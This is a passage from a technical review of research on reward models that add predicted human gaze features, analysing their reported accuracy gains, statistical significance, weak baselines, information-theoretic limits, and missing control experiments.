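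| GazeAdd, TRT alone | 68.9 | 68.9 | – | 62.3 | 62.4 | – |
| GazeAdd, five measures | 70.2 | 69.5 | – | 59.6 | 58.6 | – |
| GazeAdd, TRT and FFD | 69.0 | 68.3 | – | 60.3 | 59.3 | – |

All 30 gaze versions scored higher than the matching text-only model. The gain averages 3.8 percentage points on OASST1 and 5.5 on HelpSteer2.

The accuracy gains of over 10% cited in the paper's introduction are relative. On HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B rose from 53.3% to 62.4%, a gain of 9.1 points, or 17% in relative terms. No gain on either dataset reaches 10 points, and the largest on OASST1 is 6.0 points, or 9.2% in relative terms. The same gain in points also looks larger in relative terms when the starting accuracy is low, since 6 points are 12% of 50 but only 7.5% of 80.

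Some of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' conclusions about the reading measures don't match their own figures. They write that total reading time from Huang and Hollenstein's predictor gave the best results in most cases, but it did so in three of ten comparisons, all on HelpSteer2. They also write that adding the number of fixations, go-past time and fixation proportion to the other two RoBERTa measures helped in only one case, but it helped in six of ten. The average benefit was about 0.4 points. Go-past time is the measure most likely to show where readers became confused, so the benefit is weak evidence that the reward models used information about confusion.

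### Eighteen test pairs

Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from 65.9% to 70.2% on OASST1. On 416 pairs, that means about 292 correct instead of 274, a difference of 18 pairs. The standard error of a single accuracy on a test of this size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{416}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points. If each model had been tested on its own random sample of 416 pairs, the difference between the two accuracies would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, and a gain of 4.3 points could easily be due to chance.

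Both models scored the same pairs, however, and this makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set of pairs lowers both accuracies and leaves the difference largely unchanged. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. A paired test therefore uses only the pairs on which they disagree. If the gaze model alone is right on $b$ pairs and the text-only model alone on $c$, the test statistic is

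$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and values above 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level. Here $b - c$ is 18, but $z$ also depends on the total number of disagreements:

| Pairs on which the models disagree | Only the gaze model right | Only the text-only model right | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 49 | 31 | 2.0 |
| 140 | 79 | 61 | 1.5 |
| 182 (roughly what unrelated errors would give) | 100 | 82 | 1.3 |

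The gain would be significant if the models disagreed on no more than 84 pairs, about a fifth of the test set. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements. The calculation also treats each three-run average as if it came from a single model.

The largest gain on HelpSteer2 is 33 more correct predictions out of 364 pairs. That gives a $z$ of about 2.5 even if the two models' errors are unrelated, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the gain. But it is the largest of 15 gains on that dataset, and the largest of several noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

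Random variation in training is a separate source of error. The paper gives a ± value for each average and marks 15 of the 30 gains with asterisks, but defines neither. The asterisks presumably indicate statistical significance across the three runs. Llama 3 8B's gains on OASST1 include the largest, but none has an asterisk. This is probably because its text-only accuracy varied more than that of the other models (±2.1). A test across runs can show that retraining would probably give a similar result, but not that a new set of test pairs would.

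The 30 gains are measured against only six text-only averages, so they are not 30 separate confirmations. For example, all six gains for Llama 3 8B on HelpSteer2 are measured against the same average, 53.3%. If chance variation in training made that average two percentage points too low, all six gains are two points too large.

### Text-only models close to guessing

The low accuracy of the text-only models is a more serious problem than the size of the test sets. On HelpSteer2, the text-only Llama 3 8B got 53.3% right, or about 194 of 364 pairs. Guessing would get 182 right on average, with a standard error of 9.5, so the model may not have learned anything that helps on these pairs.

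HelpSteer2 is a demanding test. Each prompt has only two answers, whereas in OASST1 the researchers could choose the two most distinct answers from several. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least three people rated each answer and that the final version has 10,681 pairs. GazeReward used 7,351 of them, probably because most of the others had equal helpfulness ratings. Many of the pairs it used may differ only slightly.

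Obvious shortcuts don't help much either. Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 correlate with the length of the answer at only 0.08, but with correctness at 0.94. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues don't report how often the longer answer is the preferred one. The correlation allows a rough estimate. If the differences in length and helpfulness within pairs follow a normal distribution and have the same correlation $\rho$ as the ratings overall, a rule that always picks the longer answer has an accuracy of

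$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin 0.0845}{\pi} \approx 52.7\%.$$

The text-only reward models score 53.3% to 54.7%, barely above this estimate. The true figure for length could be somewhat higher, because the correlation covers the whole dataset, which includes both prompts that call for long answers and prompts that call for short ones.

Predicted gaze helped more on HelpSteer2, where preference depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. This is puzzling because predicted gaze is better suited to detecting unclear writing than false claims.

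HelpSteer2 contains enough information to train a good reward model. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on it and reached 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a chosen and a rejected answer. Their model is almost nine times as large as GazeReward's, and it learned to predict the ratings for all five attributes instead of only which answer people preferred. Wang and colleagues argue that ratings carry more information than a choice between two answers, and that models trained on such choices may reward length instead of quality.

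### Below 50% on RewardBench

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested their best OASST1 models on RewardBench. *RewardBench* (2024) lists a random scorer at 50%. Two of the three text-only models did worse than that:

| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 46.9 | 50.9 | 41.2 |
| GazeConcat | 57.8 to 58.4 | 58.1 to 58.5 | 59.9 to 60.5 |
| GazeAdd | 54.9 to 56.5 | 52.5 to 56.6 | – |

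Mistral's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%, the largest gain in the paper (19.3 points, or 47% in relative terms). With 2,985 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is only about 0.9 points. The paper does not report how much these results vary between training runs.

The text-only Mistral model's score of 41.2% is nearly ten standard errors below chance, so the model learned something from OASST1 that predicts RewardBench labels fairly well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its preferences would give 58.8% without any gaze data, within two points of the best gaze model. Most of the 19.3-point gain therefore comes from correcting a reversed preference rather than from distinguishing good answers from bad ones more reliably.

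For Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing the text-only scores would give 53.1%, so a gain of about 5 points would remain. Llama 3 8B's text-only score is close to 50%, so reversal would make no useful difference, and GazeConcat still adds more than 7 points. These two results are better evidence that the gaze models learned something new, even though the gains are much smaller than Mistral's.

All these accuracies are low compared with other reward models of the time. Wang and colleagues list these scores, as of June 2024:

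| Base model | Training data | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Open Assistant | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B (Eurus) | generated with GPT-4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (RLHFlow) | generated with GPT-4 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (ArmoRM) | generated with GPT-4 | 90.8 |

These scores are averages over four categories of prompts. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues don't say whether they averaged the same way, but the averaging method is unlikely to account for gaps of 10 to 30 points. Pythia 1.4B, which has less than a fifth of Mistral's parameters, scores about 10 points higher than the best GazeReward model.

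Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the low baseline scores to small base models and small training sets. Model size alone can't explain the scores, since two of the models in the table also build on Llama 3 8B and score 87% or more. The amount of data may matter more, but HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 pairs, was enough to train a strong 70B model. The low scores could still come from the combination of a fairly small model, little data and a training method that changes only part of the network.

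They also say that they used the RewardBench test only to show the effect of adding gaze, not to compare their models with larger ones. They acknowledge that Llama 3 and Mistral may have seen OASST1 or HelpSteer2 during earlier training, but say that any advantage should apply to both the text-only and gaze versions because both start from the same checkpoint.

This is a reasonable answer to the concern about contamination, but it doesn't address weak baselines. If a text-only model has learned almost nothing, many changes to its input or training could raise its accuracy, and a stronger text-only model might already have learned whatever the gaze features supplied. To test this, researchers would have to add predicted gaze to a reward model that performs well without it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest trying the method on larger models and datasets, which would be a partial test.

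### Higher accuracy from spread-out gaze

Lee and colleagues compared their spread-out reading times with GazeReward's original ones, training a reward model six times with each. The table lists their accuracies alongside those of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues for the same predictor and measure. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the gain from spreading, with a standard error based on the variation between runs.

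| | Text only, GazeReward (3 runs) | Gaze, GazeReward (3 runs) | Gaze, repeated (6 runs) | Spread-out gaze (6 runs) | Gain from spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeConcat | 65.9 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 68.38 ± 3.88 | 74.73 ± 1.55 | 6.4 ± 1.7 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 65.5 ± 2.1 | 69.3 ± 0.6 | 69.23 ± 4.92 | 74.81 ± 1.32 | 5.6 ± 2.1 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeAdd | 65.9 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 0.9 | 70.30 ± 1.25 | 71.89 ± 1.22 | 1.6 ± 0.7 |
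| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeAdd | 65.5 ± 2.1 | 68.9 ± 1.0 | 69.27 ± 0.81 | 71.17 ± 1.21 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 53.3 ± 0.8 | 59.1 ± 0.2 | 59.48 ± 3.66 | 62.64 ± 1.68 | 3.2 ± 1.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | – | – | 65.65 ± 2.12 | 74.20 ± 0.46 | 8.6 ± 0.9 |

Spreading improved the average in all six comparisons. The evidence is weakest for HelpSteer2, where the gain is less than two standard errors.

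The two groups' averages for ordinary gaze differ by at most 1.4 points, so the accuracy that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported for their gaze models appears to be reproducible. Lee and colleagues report no text-only model, so their results don't show whether the gain over text is also reproducible. Their 74.81% is 9.3 points higher than the 65.5% that GazeReward reports for text, but the two figures come from different experiments, and Lee and colleagues used slightly fewer OASST1 pairs (7,854 instead of 8,143). A text-only model trained with their code might have scored higher than 65.5%.

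The largest gain was on UltraFeedback, where the labels come from GPT-4 rather than human readers. This shows that accuracy can improve even when no person read the answers to label them. The gain could still reflect a human signal, since GPT-4's ratings may resemble human ones.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the number of answers per prompt explains some of the differences between datasets. UltraFeedback has four answers for nearly every prompt, and their version of OASST1 has 2.82 on average. They paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers, which makes the contrast clearer. HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, so they had to use those. They think this may also be why HelpSteer2 was the only dataset where the reading times spread further to the left than to the right.

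### What the ablation compares

An ablation changes one part of a method at a time to find out which parts matter. Lee and colleagues did this for GazeConcat with Llama 3 8B on OASST1, again with six runs per version:

| How the reading time is spread | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.23 ± 4.92 |
| Evenly over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.18 ± 1.15 |
| Bell curve with a fixed 1:4 ratio of left to right width | 71.46 ± 2.28 |
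| Bell curve with one learned width for both sides | 74.19 ± 1.86 |
| Bell curve with two learned widths | 74.81 ± 1.32 |

The last two versions differ by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. The asymmetry of human vision, which motivated the method, therefore has no clear effect on accuracy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is small relative to the variation between runs and that asymmetry can't account for the whole gain.

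The fixed curve is 3.4 points less accurate than the curve with two learned widths, even though its widths are presumably 1 and 4, close to the learned averages of 0.80 and 3.47. If the curve's shape determined accuracy, two such similar curves should perform about equally well. The learned widths vary widely between runs. Perhaps each run benefits from its own setting, or from adjusting the widths while the other parameters change, but neither explanation would require the curve to resemble human vision.

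The results on HelpSteer2 point the same way, since spreading raised the average there despite the reversed widths.

Lee and colleagues compared the shape of their learned curves with OB1-reader, the computer model of reading, but this comparison does not measure how useful the curves are for predicting preferences. Within the five-word window they examined, the learned curves put 11% of the weight to the left of the fixated word and 62% to the right. Curves with equal widths and a similar overall spread put 27% on the left and 47% on the right. The learned curves were slightly closer to OB1-reader. It would be more informative to test whether runs that match OB1-reader more closely also predict preferences better, although six runs would be too few to tell.

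### Variation between runs

The two papers agree on the average accuracy of GazeConcat but not on how much it varies. For Llama 3 8B on OASST1, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report ±0.6 and Lee and colleagues report ±4.92. On HelpSteer2, the values are ±0.2 and ±3.66. Lee and colleagues' values are standard deviations. If the true standard deviation on OASST1 were 4.92, three runs would give a standard deviation of 0.6 or less only about 1.5% of the time. Even if Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' values are standard errors, the chance would be below 5%. The same discrepancy appears in all three GazeConcat comparisons, so the two set-ups probably differ in some way that neither paper describes.

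With GazeAdd, the variation is similar in both papers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call GazeConcat the more consistent method, meaning that it improved results more evenly across datasets. But in the later experiments on OASST1, GazeConcat's accuracy varied three to six times as much between runs as GazeAdd's.

A single failed run could be responsible. Five runs at 71.2% and one at 59.2% would give an average of 69.2% and a standard deviation of 4.9, almost exactly the figures Lee and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B without spreading. They don't list the individual runs, so this is only one possibility. If so, about two of the 5.6 points gained from spreading come from avoiding a failure, and about 3.6 remain. Avoiding failed runs would still be useful, but any method that stabilises training could do the same.

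This variation also matters for the original GazeReward results. If GazeConcat's standard deviation is near 5 points, an average over three runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Llama 3 8B's 3.8-point gain on OASST1 with total reading time would then be uncertain, and the limited number of test pairs adds to that uncertainty.

### Evidence from other groups

On these datasets, no independent group appears to have repeated the central comparison between a text-only reward model and the same model with predicted gaze added. Galliamov and colleagues also built reward models that use gaze, but they mainly report how quickly a chatbot learns during later training with rewards.

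The closest related result uses measured gaze. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 38 students as they read pairs of short chatbot answers, then had them rate which they preferred. The researchers trained a small reward model on the text's surprisal and vectors from a frozen language model. When readers had a strong preference, this model predicted it with 60.1% accuracy. Adding measures of the reader's eye movements raised accuracy to as much as 63.9%.

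He and colleagues tested four combinations of eye-movement measures, and two gave gains that were significant at the 5% level (p = 0.039 and p = 0.046). The strong preferences make up about 30% of the 487 recorded readings of a pair, or roughly 146, so the best gain corresponds to only five or six readings. The students were not native English speakers, and the texts averaged 65 words, far shorter than many chatbot answers.

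The eye movements also came from the person whose preference the model had to predict, so they could reflect that person's doubts or interest, which predicted gaze cannot do.

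## Whether a feature computed from the text can add anything

A gaze predictor computes its output from the prompt and the response, which the reward model already receives. Information theory can be used to prove that this output is redundant for a model that makes ideal use of the text, but no reward model does.

### The argument from information theory

Let $X$ be a prompt with its two responses, $Y$ the label that records which response the annotator chose, and $G = g(X)$ the predicted gaze for both responses. The function $g$ is fixed, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues froze their gaze predictors. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. Mutual information, written $I$, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Anyone who knows $X$ can compute $G$ exactly, so no uncertainty about $G$ remains, with or without the label:

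$$I(Y;G\mid X) = H(G\mid X) - H(G\mid X,Y) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

$$I(Y;X,G) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;G\mid X) = I(Y;X)$$

Predicted gaze is computed from the text, so the two together are exactly as informative about the label as the text alone. A closely related theorem, the data processing inequality, gives $I(Y;g(X)) \le I(Y;X)$, which means that no computation $g$ on the text $X$ can yield more information about the label $Y$ than the text contains.

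The random draws in scanpath generators such as Eyettention II do not invalidate the argument, because they are unrelated to the annotator's choice.

Measured gaze, unlike predicted gaze, also depends on the reader. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A and 40 prefer B. They all read the same text, so a model that receives only the text can do no better than predict A every time, which is right for 60% of them. Adding predicted gaze doesn't change this. But suppose 80% of the annotators spend more time rereading the response they go on to reject. A model that also receives which response each person reread more can get 80% right by predicting the other one.

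Strictly, only the gaze of the annotator who gave the label has this advantage. Another reader's eye movements over the same two responses reflect the text and that reader's own opinions, and neither helps predict the annotator's choice if we already know how people in general respond to that text. In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded the gaze of the people who made the choices, so their data could contain additional information about those choices.

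### Information that a model can use

The proof applies to an observer who can extract everything the text contains. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a real reader can get almost none of that information until somebody decrypts the message.

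Their definition therefore includes the observer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of models that the observer can choose from, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives to label $y$ after seeing $x$. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best available model:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here inf denotes the lowest value that models in the set can reach or approach, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. Usable information is the reduction in loss compared with the best prediction without any input, $\varnothing$:

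$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)$ equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller set, processing $X$ can increase it. For example, if $X$ is encrypted text and $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of ordinary language models, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)$ is close to zero, and applying a decryption function $t$ gives a larger value, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X)\to Y)$.

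Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, reject that description because a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information.

An example shows how a redundant feature can help. Suppose people approve of plain answers to beginners and technical answers to experts, and disapprove of the other two combinations. All four combinations are equally common. The observer can use only models that pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid.

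| User | Answer | Do they match? | Do people approve? | Best prediction from user and answer | Best prediction with the match as an extra input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Plain | yes | yes | 50% | near 100% |
| Beginner | Technical | no | no | 50% | near 0% |
| Expert | Plain | no | no | 50% | near 0% |
| Expert | Technical | yes | yes | 50% | near 100% |

Neither the user nor the answer predicts approval on its own, and a weighted sum of the two cannot express whether they match. The information a weighted sum can use is therefore 0 bits without the extra input and 1 bit with it, although Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. A neural network with one hidden layer could compute the match from the user and the answer, so the extra input would add nothing.

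The example works because the extra input is exactly what determines approval. Nobody designed predicted gaze to capture what determines approval, so it could just as well make irrelevant information easier for the reward model to use.

### Why data may be the real limit

Llama 3 8B has over 450 times as many parameters as the smaller of GazeReward's predictors. Some setting of Llama's weights could very probably reproduce the predicted reading times from the text. Under the definition above, which assumes that the observer finds the best model in the set, predicted gaze should therefore add little for Llama 3 8B.

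As Zhang and colleagues explain, researchers estimate the usable information by training a model on the data they have and measuring its loss on held-out examples. In practice this won't be the best possible model, so the estimate depends on the size of the training set and on how the model is trained. GazeReward's 6,567 training pairs from OASST1 provide at most one bit of supervision each, about 820 bytes in total. With so little data, the model may not learn a useful property of the text that it could in principle compute.

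These estimates also assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. GazeReward's results on RewardBench do not meet this assumption, because the models were trained on OASST1. A gain on RewardBench may show that gaze changed how a model generalises, but it does not measure usable information in OASST1.

The gaze predictor also brings in data that the reward model never saw. Let $D$ be the preference data used for training and $E$ the eye-tracking recordings behind the predictor. For a new pair with text $X$, the quantity

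$$I(Y;E\mid X,D)$$

can be greater than zero. The earlier proof treats the relation between text and preference as known. A reward model has to learn that relation from examples, and recordings of readers could help if people tend to prefer text that they read in a certain way. For instance, a few thousand preference pairs may include too few convoluted sentences to show that annotators dislike them. A predictor trained on tens of thousands of words might already assign such sentences long reading times, and the reward model would then only have to learn that long reading times count against an answer.

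This is the best argument for predicted gaze, but it is limited because the reward model starts from a language model trained on far more text than any gaze predictor, so it already has plenty of evidence about which words are rare or unexpected. The eye-tracking data can add only what the model can't learn from text, such as how much a rare name slows readers down even when the context makes it predictable.

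### Other ways to get the same gain

Adding predicted gaze to a reward model also adds trainable parameters and dropout, and in GazeConcat it roughly doubles the input. Any of these changes could raise accuracy, as could the gaze information itself. Researchers can test these explanations separately by training other versions of the model in which one part of the gaze input is missing or replaced.

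| Possible source of the gain | Control | Result if this source explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor learned from readers | An untrained predictor | The gain disappears |
| Long reading times on the right words | Shuffled gaze | The gain disappears |
| A plain measure of word difficulty | Length, frequency and surprisal in place of gaze | The gain remains |
| Extra trainable parameters | Random features through the same projector | The gain remains |
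| Regularisation by dropout | The same constant for every token, with and without dropout | The gain remains only with dropout |
| Longer input in GazeConcat | Blank extra tokens | The gain remains |
| Response length that is easier to read off | Test pairs with responses of equal length | The gain disappears on these pairs |

Predicted gaze can be shuffled in two ways. The first shuffles the values within a text. If the predicted reading times for "the ambiguous treaty" are 2, 10 and 4, the shuffled values might be 4, 2 and 10. Each value is now on the wrong word, but the average is still 5.3, so the shuffle wouldn't affect a reward model that uses only the average difficulty of a text. GazeConcat makes the average easy to use, so this version alone could be misleading. The second version gives each response the predicted gaze of a different text of the same length, which also removes the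 information about overall difficulty.

An untrained predictor has the same architecture but has not been trained on reading times. For the RoBERTa predictor, researchers could randomise only the final layer, which would keep RoBERTa's language pretraining, or the whole network, which would remove it. If a random final layer on top of the original RoBERTa worked as well as GazeReward's predictor, the benefit would come from combining two language models, and the eye-tracking data would be unnecessary.

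The difficulty control matters most, since predicted reading times depend largely on word difficulty. Huang and colleagues' experiment with next-word prediction included a simple version, and word frequency did slightly better than predicted gaze. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to make the test exact, using conditional usable information, which measures what one input adds to another. If $\Phi$ contains length, frequency and surprisal, the contribution of gaze beyond text and difficulty is

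$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X,\Phi) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X,\Phi,G).$$

Suppose the average test loss is 0.95 bits with text alone, 0.91 with difficulty added and 0.905 with gaze added as well. The full model improves on text alone by 0.045 bits, but gaze accounts for only 0.005 of that, and Zhang and colleagues treat any gain below 0.01 as zero. Even a crude feature can explain a lot. In one of their examples, a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the whole text contained 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words alone contained 0.563.

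Dropout should have a separate control because it makes the gaze vectors noisy. During training, GazeAdd adds a slightly different vector each time the model processes the same word. Such noise often keeps a model from memorising a small training set. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that they had to adjust the learning rate during training to reduce overfitting in GazeReward.

Blank tokens test whether the extra positions in GazeConcat help by themselves. These positions come before the text and have no access to it, so the model cannot use them for further computation about the answer. They could still help, because trainable vectors at the start of an input can change how a language model processes everything that follows. A fine-tuning method called prefix tuning relies on this effect.

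The length of the gaze block also indicates the length of the response. Both inputs in a pair contain the same prompt, so any difference in the length of the gaze block comes from the responses. Blank tokens would show the same difference, so researchers also need pairs of equal length. Zhang and colleagues found that a difference in length between responses is a common artefact in preference datasets, a superficial property from which a model can predict the label. Length is less likely to explain a gain on HelpSteer2, where it has little relation to helpfulness. Testing only on matched pairs would make accuracy estimates less precise. If one in ten of the 416 test pairs from OASST1 had responses of similar length, the standard error of a single accuracy would be about 7 points.

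### What the reward-model papers tested

None of the three papers on reward models with predicted gaze reports any of these controls. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compare each model only with the same model without gaze, which shows whether the whole addition helps but not which part of it does.

Blank positions cannot account for every gain, because GazeAdd does not lengthen the input and all 12 of its versions still beat the text-only model. One reading measure from an LSTM and five from RoBERTa produced gains of broadly similar size. That could be because all the measures reflect word difficulty, or because the values themselves hardly matter.

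Lee and colleagues vary how reading times spread over neighbouring tokens while keeping the projector, its dropout and the input length the same, so none of these can explain the accuracy gained from spreading. They report no text-only model and no shuffled or random gaze, so the original gain over text remains unexplained. A simple extension would shuffle the predicted reading times before spreading them. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would not depend on which words are predicted to be slow to read.

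Galliamov and colleagues trained chatbots with a gaze-augmented reward model and compared them with chatbots trained in the ordinary way. They also used predicted gaze to divide a response's reward among its tokens, but did not compare this with random, shuffled or equal shares.

Some of these controls would be cheap to run, since they only require replacing the numbers that go into the projector. The small test sets are a bigger obstacle. Suppose gaze is truly 2 points better than a difficulty measure, and the two models disagree on 20% of pairs. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a paired test needs about

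$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.02/\sqrt{0.2}}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}900$$

pairs, more than nine times as many as in the OASST1 test set. Lee and colleagues had about 62,000 usable pairs from UltraFeedback, of which they could set aside enough for such a test. Their labels come from GPT-4, though, so the test would not show whether gaze helps to predict human choices.

### Random scanpaths in other language tasks

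Earlier work on other tasks has used controls of this kind. Khurana and colleagues added scanpaths from ScanTextGAN to text classifiers, and also trained a version that received random noise instead, to check whether the gain came only from the larger number of parameters.

The experiments covered six tasks. Two of them, sentiment and sarcasm detection, used 994 short texts for which seven people's eye movements were available. The other four had no gaze data: classifying sentiment in film reviews (SST), judging whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC and QQP), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The first two rows show F1 scores, which combine how many of the true cases a model finds with how often the cases it flags are correct. The other rows show accuracy. All values are percentages averaged over five runs.

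| | No scanpaths | Random noise | Generated scanpaths | Real scanpaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 78.4 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Sarcasm | 94.4 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| SST | 80.9 | 80.6 | 81.4 | – |
| MRPC | 69.0 | 66.2 | 69.7 | – |
| RTE | 61.6 | 58.0 | 62.1 | – |
| QQP | 85.0 | 84.9 | 85.8 | – |

On the 994 texts, random noise produced about 30% of the gain in sentiment detection and none of the gain in sarcasm detection. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the extra parameters do not explain the improvement, and the table supports this. But the generator computes its scanpaths from the vectors of BERT, another pretrained language model, so a scanpath may also give the classifier useful information about the sentence that is unrelated to human reading. A comparison with random noise cannot test for this, but a comparison with an untrained generator or a measure of word difficulty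 could.

The results also show why a noise control cannot replace a text-only model. On MRPC and RTE, noise lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 points, so the gain from generated scanpaths looks much larger when measured against noise than against plain text. The gain over plain text is only 0.5 to 0.8 points on the last four tasks.

Real scanpaths did no better than generated ones, although measured gaze can contain information about the reader. This may be because most people agree on whether a film review is positive, so differences between readers are of little help in predicting the right label. Preferences between two good answers vary more from person to person.

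### Synthetic scanpaths with little human data behind them

Deng, Prasse and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding*, used stronger classifiers than ScanTextGAN did. They point out that on tasks without gaze data, ScanTextGAN scored below a fine-tuned BERT that uses no gaze. On SST, for example, BERT reaches 93.1%, while the earlier classifier with generated scanpaths reaches 81.4%. GazeReward's text-only baselines are similarly weak.

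Their system rearranges BERT's vectors in the order in which a reader's eyes would land on the words, including repeated visits, and passes the new sequence to a small recurrent network. The original Eyettention generates the order. It first learned from 69 native English speakers reading 5,456 newspaper sentences, and then adapted to each task during training. On the same 994 texts, the F1 scores for sentiment, with standard errors, were:

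| Classifier | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 82.93 ± 2.26 |
| Human scanpaths | 85.81 ± 1.16 |
| Generator trained on human gaze, then on the task | 85.35 ± 1.77 |
| Generator trained on human gaze only | 84.52 ± 1.79 |
| Generator trained on the task only | 85.03 ± 1.60 |

Synthetic scanpaths scored within half a point of human ones. The result in the last row matters more for reward models, because a generator never trained on human gaze still achieved 87% of the gain over BERT. Deng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training are important because leaving out either lowered the score. But the drops are only 0.3 and 0.8 points, far smaller than the standard errors, so the experiment offers little evidence that the human recordings were necessary.

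Part of the gain could come from averaging. The system bases its decision on seven scanpaths per sentence, while BERT makes a single prediction. Averaging several predictions often improves accuracy, and performance did rise with the number of scanpaths, up to seven. One test would be to reorder the words at random seven times and average those predictions.

The researchers also varied the amount of training data on GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks that includes the four above. These are the average scores:

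| Training examples per task | BERT alone | With synthetic scanpaths | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60.50 | 62.75 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 67.23 | 68.64 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 70.49 | 71.78 | 1.29 |
| All (2,500 to 392,000) | 78.54 | 78.51 | −0.03 |

The last row comes from a different test set, so it is not fully comparable with the others. Still, the pattern fits the idea of usable information, which is that a feature computed from the text helps when examples are scarce and stops helping once the model has enough data to learn the same thing from the text. Regularisation would produce a similar pattern, because it also matters most when the training set is small.

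If the same holds for reward models, the benefit of predicted gaze should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows. GazeReward used about 6,000 training pairs from each dataset. Lee and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which is about ten times as large, but they had no text-only model for comparison. It therefore remains unknown whether predicted gaze still improves preference accuracy at that scale.

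## Predicted and measured gaze on preferred and rejected responses

If predicted gaze helps a reward model because it reflects how people read answers they like, then predicted gaze should differ between preferred and rejected answers in the same way as measured gaze. OASST-ETC tests this most directly. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they chose between chatbot answers, then ran Li and Rudzicz's RoBERTa model, one of the two gaze predictors used in GazeReward, on the same texts.

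### How the experiment worked

The researchers selected 360 English prompts from OASST1 and, for each, the two responses that the original volunteers had ranked furthest apart. Each response had to fit on one screen, and the average length was 58 words. The 24 participants all held at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English. Each received 45 prompts, could skip up to 15 on unfamiliar subjects, and judged 30. They read the two responses one after the other and then chose between them.

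Three people shared each set of prompts, and the paper averages their reading measures when more than one read the same response. The participants made 720 choices across 326 pairs, so the average pair had only about 2.2 readers.

The tracker recorded 60 positions per second, compared with 500 in ZuCo. First fixations lasted 340 milliseconds on average, while the average fixation in OneStop lasted 192. Judging answers may slow people down, but a slow tracker may also merge nearby short fixations.

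The correction for vertical drift may also introduce errors. When a fixation landed on a different line from the previous one but further to the right, the software moved it back to the previous line. This repairs a common recording error, but it also misplaces the fixations of someone who actually jumped to a later line.

### The size of the differences

On average, people spent more time per word on the rejected responses. The table gives each difference as Cohen's $d$, the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive $d$ means the measure was higher on average for the rejected responses. The percentages in brackets were not in the paper and have been calculated separately.

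| | Measured, 326 pairs | Predicted, 322 pairs | Measured, 107 "unanimous" pairs | Predicted, 107 "unanimous" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | 0.20 (58%) | 0.12 (55%) | 0.26 (60%) | 0.09 (54%) |
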